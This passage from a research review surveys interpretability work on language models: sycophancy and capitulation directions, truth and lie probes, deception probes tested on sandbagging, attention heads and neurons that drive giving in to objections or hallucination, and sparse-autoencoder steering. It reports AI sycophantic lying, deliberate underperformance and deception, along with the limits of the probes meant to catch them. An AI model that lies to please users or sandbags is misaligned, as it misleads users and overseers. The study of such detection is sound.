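3. They used the same procedure to distinguish prompts with an objection from prompts without one, as a check that it could find a real difference.
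4. They required an AUROC of at least 0.70, and a score more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average, before testing whether the direction controlled behaviour.

The check in step 3 succeeded, with an AUROC of 1.000 in both models, but the capitulation direction failed at step 4. Qwen's score was 0.582, slightly above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.574 but well below 0.70. Llama's was 0.548, below its shuffled-label threshold of 0.581. The researchers had set the requirements in advance, so they did not go on to steer or ablate.

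Without step 1, they would have reported a direction that did not generalise. In an early sample of 52 cases from Qwen, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the cases used to compute it, but only 0.53 on held-out questions, where chance is 0.5. Like a probe's training accuracy, the first score means little with so few cases and 1,536 dimensions.

The negative result is convincing evidence against a strong signal at this position in these two models. But the check in step 3 used two sets of prompts with visibly different text, so it doesn't show that the procedure would find a subtle difference. Hsu and colleagues found that a direction can steer well while detecting poorly, so a direction that fails a detection test may still control the behaviour. The relevant signal may be in individual attention heads, which *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examines for the same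 kind of reversal.

### Sycophancy across training stages

Researchers often blame sycophancy on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, because people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026), using three open models whose developers had released versions from each training stage. The table shows how often each version was sycophantic, in per cent, on three measures. The first is the share of objections that led the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The second is how often the model sided with the user's opinion, and the third combines several kinds of social sycophancy, such as unwarranted validation.

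| Measure | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitulation | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
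| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The table also shows different forms of sycophancy moving in opposite directions. In all three families, the version after supervised fine-tuning capitulated less than the base model but sided with users' opinions more often, which would be surprising if one fixed tendency controlled both. SmolLM3 has a version between the base model and the fine-tuned one, which capitulated in only 24.5% of cases and sided with the user's opinion in 96.1%. Supervised fine-tuning then raised capitulation to 53.4% and lowered opinion agreement to 91.8%.

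Yang and colleagues then computed a sycophancy direction for each final model from 450 pairs of answers to opinion questions, in the style of CAA. They steered the models on 20 prompts in which users sought approval for bad ideas or false beliefs, such as the belief that the tongue has separate zones for sweet and salty tastes. A judge model rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding the direction at layer 15 raised the average rating by 26.5 points in SmolLM3, 27.0 in Tülu and 7.2 in OLMo. Random directions of the same length changed the average by 4.0, 1.0 and −3.6 points, so merely disturbing the model does not explain the effect in SmolLM3 and Tülu.

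In multiple-choice tests, SmolLM3 normally gave the sycophantic answer a probability of 0.83. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.57, but adding it also lowered it, to 0.65. In 200 of the 300 questions, option A was "Agree" and option B was "Disagree", and the vector pushed the model towards "Agree" even when the user's stated views made "Disagree" the sycophantic answer. Swapping the two options moved the push from A to B, so it depended more on the word "Agree" than on the letter. Steering only the model's own turn removed most of this push, leaving a small effect in the expected direction in SmolLM3 and Tülu and none in OLMo.

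Yang and colleagues argue that this bias doesn't affect the results from the 20 open-ended prompts, because agreeing is the sycophantic response to all of them. For the same reason, those prompts can't distinguish a sycophancy direction from a general agreement direction. Telling the two apart would require matching prompts in which the user is right.

The researchers also used the direction to look for sources of sycophancy in the training data, by averaging the projections of sample texts onto it. Supervised fine-tuning data scored about as high as preference data, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples of it. But the highest-scoring datasets for OLMo and Tülu consisted largely of mathematics problems. The scores may reflect a cheerful tone or named characters rather than sycophancy, so they are weak evidence about where sycophancy comes from, and the behaviour of the successive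 versions is better evidence.

### Several directions or one agreement direction

The evidence for a separate direction is strongest for praise. Its direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction for agreement throughout the network, and praise can be steered separately. The main weakness is that Vennemeyer and colleagues could test changes in praise only on artificial prompts.

Sycophantic and genuine agreement are harder to separate, and much of the conflict between the studies arises because they defined their contrasts differently. Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement, which favours whatever the two kinds of agreement share. Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled true and false agreement differently, so their vectors also include the difference between true and false replies. Both results fit a general agreement direction that combines with a separate truth signal. Pandey's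 *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports such a signal in twelve open models, where the same attention heads signal that a statement is wrong even when the model agrees with it.

The layer may also matter. Buchan steered at layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two agreement directions are almost identical in early layers. But the layer can't be the whole explanation, because Buchan's vector also reduced justified agreement at layer 16. Where activations are measured helps explain why Aamir and Bin Adil found so little. Just before a reply, a probe has to predict whether the model will agree, while at the end of the reply the text already shows whether it did.

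Whether one direction is enough also seems to depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared steering vectors for sycophancy about facts and about opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors changed the sycophancy rate by up to 68% and 80% on their own kind of question, and by up to 64% and 82% on the other kind. In Llama 3.1 8B, they changed it by up to 22% and 59% on their own kind, but only 11% and 19% on the other. One direction therefore seems to be enough in Gemma but not in Llama. Buchan's method barely worked in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, where it lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

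Some evidence suggests a simpler mechanism. In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël traces sycophancy in ten of eleven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to the dominant subspace of a single MLP weight matrix. The study covers cases where models disown a fact because the user believes the opposite, so its finding may hold for that form of sycophancy but not for flattery. A subspace can also contain more than one direction.

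Researchers could use the existing vectors to test whether sycophantic agreement has its own direction or shares a single direction with all agreement. They would need questions on which a model agrees with about half of the true claims and half of the false ones, so that both rates can rise or fall. If there is only one agreement direction, adding any of the vectors should move the two rates together. If sycophantic agreement has its own direction, subtracting it should lower agreement with false claims without changing agreement with true ones.

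## Truthfulness and lying

A developer could use a direction for truth to check whether a model represents its own statement as false, even when the text is convincing. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether models have one such direction, several, or none that works beyond the data used to find it.

### The dispute over one truth direction

*The Geometry of Truth* argued for a single direction. It used short, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded activations at the closing full stop in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, the activations for true and false statements separated clearly. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers also classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. The probes were not just detecting likely text. "France" is the likeliest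 country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false, and probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on statements like this.

Critics also focused on negation. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained the failure with two directions. One separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they are negated. The other depends on polarity, so it ranks true statements above false ones when they are affirmative and below them when they are negated. In the following example, the first coordinate is general truth and the second is the polarity-dependent one:

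| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Negated | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

The difference in means for affirmative statements points along (1, 2). Its dot product with a true negated statement is 1 − 4 = −3, and with a false one it is 3, so this probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones. When the training data includes both affirmative and negated statements, the averages for true and false statements are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their difference lies along the first coordinate alone and separates true from false statements of both kinds.

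Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, the layer Bürger's team had analysed, and by the middle of the network the general direction dominated. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe one stage of the model's computation.

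### Logic, counting and arithmetic

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues argue that the failures on negation come from the models, not the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. Beating chance is a weak standard, and they tested only one layer of each model. In Llama 3.1 8B they used about layer 12, where the polarity-dependent direction is still strong, so a later layer might have given better results. In the same model, probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on three of the topics.

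Probes do worse on statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Performance also fell quickly on arithmetic with more than one operation. This may be partly because a model of this size has not computed the answer by the end of the statement, which would leave no judgement for a probe to detect. Probe directions also depended on the prompt, and asking the model whether a simple factual statement was correct gave directions almost perpendicular to those found without the question.

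*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion about a related property, whether a model's own answer is correct. Across seven datasets, the directions for different tasks were largely perpendicular, and training on a mixture of tasks did not overcome this.

### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are partly right, because a model can have general and specialised truth directions at the same time. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of truth:

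- definitional ("A triangle has three sides");
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level");
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C");
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor");
- ethical, where the model judges whether a described action is wrong.

They added two unusual kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. In the honest case, the user favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a direction that represented only agreement could not distinguish the lies from the honest replies.

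For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A false statement then did what the user asked, so the researchers labelled it honest and labelled a true statement a lie. These labels are debatable, but they separate literal truth from what the prompt asks for.

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but had an AUROC of about 0.55 on the two unusual kinds of lie. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, as one would expect if they partly track literal truth with the labels reversed. A single probe trained on all the data did about as well on each dataset as the best specialised probe.

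The sycophantic result could also arise if the model treated the expert's opinion as evidence and came to represent its new answer as true. A truth probe would then be correct not to flag the reply. Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the model had been confident in its original answer, or had been correct, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

### Why poor transfer does not rule out a general direction

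A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and several properties may do so equally well. In ordinary statements, a true claim is also what the prompt calls for. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation represents literal truth and the second represents whether the statement fits the prompt:

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | (1, 1), honest | (−1, −1), lie |
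| Prompt to be dishonest | (1, −1), lie | (−1, 1), honest |

The difference in means computed from the ordinary prompts points along (1, 1). Under the dishonest prompt, it gives both kinds of statement a score of zero, so it performs at chance. Yet the second coordinate classifies all four cases correctly. Poor transfer shows only that training on ordinary prompts did not isolate this direction. The example also suggests that the general direction in Llama does not simply represent literal truth, because a direction that did would misclassify every expectation-inverted statement.

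Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, showed the same thing with real data. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. It had an AUROC of 0.61. When they restricted the probe to about 14 principal components of the role-play activations and retrained it on the same role-play data, the AUROC rose to 0.83. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that transfers to sandbagging, which ordinary training had missed. However, they needed labelled sandbagging examples to choose the components, so this is not a method for detecting unknown kinds of lie. When a language model chose the components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without any sandbagging data, the AUROC rose only to 0.66.

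Training one probe on several kinds of lie has a similar limit. The combined probe that Ying and colleagues trained worked on the kinds of lie in its training data, but they warn that new kinds could still evade it.

### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two truth probes agree. In Llama 3.3 70B, it was near zero for probes from most pairs of domains, including some pairs where a probe trained on one domain worked almost perfectly on the other. The activations varied mainly along about 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores, but they count fully towards its cosine similarity with another probe.

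Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by taking account of how much the test activations vary in each direction. For probe directions a and b, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples.

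For example, suppose two probes have directions a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), and the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes the probes look almost opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, because both probes' scores depend mostly on the first coordinate.

Ying and colleagues tested how well both measures predict the performance of a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another. The Mahalanobis cosine between that probe and one trained on the test dataset explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, while ordinary cosine explained 56%. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues repeated the comparison for deception probes in the same model and found that Mahalanobis cosine explained 82% and ordinary cosine 19%.

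They also explain why the measure works so well. If the probe trained on the test dataset is nearly perfect, its scores almost match the labels, so another probe's correlation with those scores is close to its correlation with the labels, which already measures how well it classifies. Correlating the other probe's scores with the labels explained even more of the variance, 93%. Because the Mahalanobis cosine requires a probe trained on the test dataset, it can't predict transfer to a domain without labelled examples. It is more useful for showing that perpendicular probes may measure much the same thing. This weakens the geometric part of the argument in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, but not its finding that training on mixed tasks failed.

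### Separating general from specialised directions

Iterative nullspace projection, which Malik and ElSherief used for personas, trains a linear classifier, removes its direction from the activations, and repeats. Each new classifier has to use a direction perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the procedure can find several directions for truth.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) applies this procedure to deception. Ying and colleagues ran it in stages, first on all domains together, then on smaller groups, and finally on each domain alone. The first direction from all the domains was 85% accurate on logical statements, 100% accurate on a model's lies about insider trading, and somewhere in between on the other domains. Most directions from the final stage were accurate in their own domain but near chance elsewhere.

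This is good evidence for general directions. The specialised directions are harder to interpret, because after so many removals a classifier may rely on leftover regularities in how a dataset was written. A language model wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it may have introduced such regularities.

They also looked for directions that only some domains share, using a concept-erasure method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). LEACE changes the activations as little as possible, on average, while making the mean for true statements equal to the mean for false ones. This leaves nothing for a linear classifier to learn. The experiment had three steps:

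1. Erase the difference between true and false statements in one domain, such as definitional truth, and apply the same change to the activations from every domain.
2. Train new probes on each of the other domains.
3. Test each new probe on all the domains.

Performance on the erased domain fell to chance, as the method guarantees. The new probes still worked perfectly in their own domains, so they did not depend on what had been erased. They transferred well to some of the remaining domains and failed on others, depending on which domain had been erased. The best-fitting model of these results relied mostly on directions shared by three to six domains and did not rely heavily on a direction shared by all of them.

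### Reading truth and steering with it

The general direction reads truth well but was slightly harmful for steering. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Specialised directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it raised the wrong answer's probability more. The effective specialised directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less probable.

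Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specialised directions, and that only the specialised ones affect the output. The comparison also favoured the specialised directions because most of them came from factual statements like those in the test. The general direction partly reflected sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The effects are small enough that random directions of the same length would be a useful control.

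*The Geometry of Truth* had reported much stronger steering. It computed a difference-in-means direction from statements about cities and their negations, then used it to steer Llama 2 70B as the model labelled statements about Spanish words true or false. Adding the direction to the activations for false statements moved the model's judgement 81% of the way to its usual judgement of true ones. Subtracting it from the activations for true statements moved the judgement 95% of the way to the usual judgement of false ones.

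The task may explain much of the contrast. A model needs to represent a statement's truth to label it, but may not use that representation when recalling a name. The method for finding the direction matters too. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the direction from a logistic probe trained on the same statements about cities moved the model's judgements only 33% and 52% of the way, compared with 85% and 97% for the difference in means, although the two methods had similar accuracy.

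The difference in mean activations between likely and unlikely text was a poor guide to truth on several datasets, but it still moved the 13-billion-parameter model's judgements 70% and 54% of the way. It may have worked on statements about Spanish words because the true ones are usually more probable.

### Sycophantic lying after post-training

Post-training seems to make language models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their respective chat versions. The probe directions also became less similar. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same change, but two Qwen models showed it only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

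They suggest that this separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. But the evidence is correlational, and Yang and colleagues show that post-training makes some kinds of sycophancy more common and others less common.

### Probes for deception

Deception probes are meant to detect an intention to mislead rather than the falsehood of a statement. A common method is to give a model the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive, then train a probe to tell the two cases apart. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the two instructions explained 71% of the variation in the probes' performance, far more than the layer or the choice of facts.

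They then tested probes on ten deception datasets. With standard instructions, the average AUROC was 0.69. The best single replacement raised it to 0.72, and choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.80. The 0.80 is optimistic because they chose each probe by its results on the test data. However, experiments with synthetic data suggest that matching probes to a known type of deception helps.

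Persona directions do not require labelled lies. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They took the difference in means between the two groups of roles as a deception direction. They also ran PCA on the role vectors and trained probes on the first three components. These probes usually transferred between datasets better than probes trained on full activations.

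Al Zami and colleagues extended the method to four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and added roles in which the model denies knowing things. The table gives AUROCs, first for transfer between datasets and then for a test in which lies and honest answers use the same words. In that test, a model says it does not know the answer to a hazardous question, which is a lie only if it does know. The last column gives the score that 97.5% of random directions fell below.

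| Model | Transfer: probe trained on one dataset | Transfer: persona direction | Same words: persona direction | Same words: knowledge direction | Same words: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

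The persona direction transferred better than the ordinary probe in every model except Qwen, and getting Qwen to play its roles more convincingly did not fix this. When the wording was the same, the persona direction did at most marginally better than the best random directions. On lies about knowledge, it therefore seems to respond mostly to how a reply is worded.

The knowledge direction did better on this test. The researchers found it by inserting the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, then subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. The direction clearly beat the random directions in Llama and Mistral, narrowly beat them in Qwen and failed in Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. Even the successes are inconclusive, because the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions.

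These directions also differed more in how they changed Llama's behaviour than in how well they detected its lies. On a separate set of Llama's lies, the persona direction and a supervised probe had almost the same AUROC, 0.977 and 0.971. The researchers then added each direction while Llama answered 27 prompts that gave it a reason to hide a fact. The persona direction reduced the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, where 1 means full disclosure. The probe's direction reduced it only to 0.39, a drop that could be due to chance. The persona direction also made Llama talk like the deceptive characters, so it may have reduced disclosure by changing the model's speaking style.

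A practical lie detector must rarely flag honest answers, so a high AUROC is not enough. At thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, the persona direction caught 47% of the lies in Llama, 43% in Gemma, 14% in Mistral and 2% in Qwen.

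## Behaviours carried by a few features, attention heads or neurons

Some set of attention heads and MLP neurons, perhaps a handful or perhaps many thousands, must write to a behaviour's direction in the residual stream. Researchers have looked for small sets of heads behind sycophancy and of neurons behind hallucination. Others have searched for the assistant character among the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These latents are learned features rather than parts of the model.

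### Latents behind the assistant character

*Many Are My Names* looked for the features that make up the default assistant character in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers collected 42,500 short samples. In each, the model answered as the assistant, played one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog), or wrote a story. They recorded which latents were active at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I", in layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34 layers.

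Between about 12,000 and 31,000 latents were active at these tokens in each layer. The researchers discarded those that

- were active in too few samples (under 40% for tokens between turns, 60% for pronouns);
- were about equally active whoever was speaking;
- stopped being active when the researchers reworded the prompt;
- had no consistent effect on the text when added or subtracted.

This left 529 latents across the three layers. Only 15 of them made the model act more like the assistant when added, for example by making a role-played character offer help or mention being an AI. Another 11 had the opposite effect, making the text more literary when added and making characters sound like the assistant again when subtracted.

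A latent can move activations from the assistant towards the role-played characters just because its direction overlaps with the axis between them. To correct for this, the researchers added and subtracted each latent and measured the separation between the two results along the axis in later layers. They did the same with 40 random latents and fitted a line that predicts the separation from a latent's cosine similarity with the axis. Any separation beyond the prediction must come from how the network responds. For example, if random latents with a cosine of 0.1 typically produce a separation of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a literary latent with the same cosine produces 2.5, it exceeds the prediction by 1.5, or three standard deviations.

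At the layers where their effects were largest, the 11 latents exceeded the prediction by 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations. This is good evidence for the strongest ones, but about one in six random latents would exceed the prediction by more than one standard deviation at any given layer if their scatter is roughly normal. The paper's very small p-values show that a latent's effect is consistent across prompts, not that it is larger than a random latent's.

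A second control used 150 random directions instead of latents. Of these, 86 changed the text consistently enough to pass the last filter, which shows how easily strong steering produces some describable effect. None brought out the assistant, whereas three or four would be expected to if such directions were as common as among the selected latents.

Two of the literary latents were active mostly during role-play. One was active in 7.7% of ordinary assistant samples and in 91% to 100% of role-play samples. The researchers found a similar latent in Llama 3.1 8B that was never active in ordinary assistant samples. When a simulated user kept up an emotional tone for ten turns, this latent rose from zero to its usual role-play level by the fourth turn, while its counterpart in Gemma rose immediately. These latents may therefore help explain persona drift, although the researchers do not claim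 that they are necessary or sufficient for it.

The decomposition also includes a latent for comforting the user, which was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for each of the four roles. A difference in means would hide this shared component, because subtracting one average from the other would largely cancel it.

### Attention heads and giving in to objections

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* studied how Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B give in when a user doubts their answers. The models answered questions about common misconceptions, and the user then replied with doubts such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The researchers trained logistic probes to distinguish conversations in which a model dropped a correct answer from ones in which it kept it. In Gemma, probe accuracy peaked at 99.6% in the residual stream (layer 15) and 97.3% in the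 MLPs (around layer 10). Only a few individual attention heads in the middle layers gave accurate probes.

The probes' near-perfect accuracy is surprising, because in two smaller models Aamir and Bin Adil found almost no signal for capitulation just before the second answer. The probes may partly have detected the wording of the replies, since sycophantic ones tended to open with an apology.

The researchers then steered against the probe directions in each kind of component. The table shows how often the models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

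| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Prompt to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The effect in Llama is large, even compared with random directions, but the effect in Gemma could be chance. The reported percentages imply a test set of 164 questions, on which Gemma gave up 31 of 90 correct answers with head steering and 35 of 86 without it. Its accuracy after the objection improved more, from 42.6% to 53.6%, partly because it corrected more of its wrong first answers. On two other question sets, head steering lowered the capitulation rate by 1 to 8 percentage points.

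In Llama, adding a fixed vector to a head's output also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, because only a matrix multiplication lies between them. Adding the right vectors to the stream at the same layers would therefore have exactly the same effect, so these results do not show that the residual stream is a bad place to steer. The direction that failed came from the residual-stream probe, and logistic directions are often poor for steering. The head intervention also had the advantage of acting on several heads at once, and the researchers searched over both the number of heads and the steering strength. Probing individual heads does seem to be a better way to find useful directions.

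To see what the heads respond to, the researchers compared the 32 heads in Gemma whose probes were most accurate with the 32 whose probes were least accurate. The first group attended mostly to the end of the conversation, including the user's objection and the model's apology. The researchers suggest that steering works by reducing this attention. But adding a vector to a head's output does not change where that head attends, so any reduction would have to occur in later layers.

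The heads' sycophancy directions also differed from previously published truthfulness directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness made both its first and second answers more accurate, but did not change how often it capitulated.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

The smallest sets of components come from work on hallucination, in which a model gives a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured the length of the vector it wrote as a fraction of its MLP's whole output. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from these fractions, with a penalty on the absolute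 size of the weights:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ |wⱼ|

This penalty, known as L1, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Between 0.01 and 0.35 in every thousand neurons were left with positive weights, or about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. With these, the classifier was 70% to 84% accurate on new trivia answers, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. It usually also worked on medical questions and on questions about things that don't exist. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where it was only 43% accurate on questions about things that don't exist, worse than with random neurons.

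Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models accept more false premises, follow more misleading text, abandon more correct answers when challenged and comply with more jailbreaks. They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply. The effects did not always increase steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, sycophancy rose at first and then fell. The researchers acknowledge that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough to reduce hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

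Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) later found much weaker control in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, with stricter labels and fewer selected neurons. Detection worked again, with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on medical questions in Gemma. But switching the neurons off changed accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points on trivia in Gemma and 0.9 on medical questions in the medical model.

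Cavus and colleagues take these small changes as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but accuracy fell in both cases, and removing a cause of false answers should not lower it. The models may have declined to answer more often, which the scoring rule counts as wrong, or the intervention may have slightly impaired the models overall. The researchers did not test other abilities, and they call such tests the most important next step.

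They also found that the selected neurons were largely interchangeable with others. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values, makes the choice among such neurons arbitrary. If two neurons always have the same value, weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give identical predictions and the same penalty of 1, so slight noise in the data can determine which neuron the classifier keeps. A penalty on squared weights would be 1, 1 and 0.5, which favours splitting the weight between the two neurons. When the researchers switched to this penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons were still among the top-ranked ones.

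No neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets, but a classifier trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.87 on medical questions, so different neurons can carry much the same signal. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on a more varied set of six domains, including law, finance and insecure code. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. The neurons may therefore generalise between kinds of factual question but not to every kind of error.

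Safety behaviour seems to involve far more neurons than hallucination does. Cavus and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2024) restored 90% of safety behaviour by intervening on roughly 5% of a model's neurons. That share is more than a hundred times the largest reported for hallucination.

### Sparse features compared with differences in means

An SAE offers thousands of ready-made directions, while a difference in means requires labelled examples of each concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept was the published label of an SAE latent, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The other methods learned from 144 examples per concept. For steering, a judge model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall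 score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
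| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The difference in means beat the SAE on both tasks, but neither steered nearly as well as a prompt. Choosing the SAE's latents with the same labelled examples the difference in means used raised its detection AUROC to 0.917, so most of its weakness in detection came from the latents' labels. This did not improve steering. The detection test was easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Concepts like a bridge are easy to spot in text, so this ranking of methods may not hold for refusal or sycophancy.

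*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) later showed that the choice of latent matters more for steering than Wu and colleagues had allowed for. It distinguishes latents that detect something in the input from latents that promote particular words in the output. One latent in Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary", but strengthening it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Latents rarely did both well. The researchers therefore strengthened each latent on a neutral prompt and kept only those that made their associated words more likely.

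They report that this improves steering two- to threefold. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the best scores were 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, against 0.191 and 0.140 in *AxBench*. But their own scores without the filter were 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter improved them only by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The filter also drops concepts whose latents steer badly, while the scores for the other methods cover all the concepts. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) likewise found that choosing latents by their effect on the model's output improved steering in three models, though the relative gain was smallest in the largest model.

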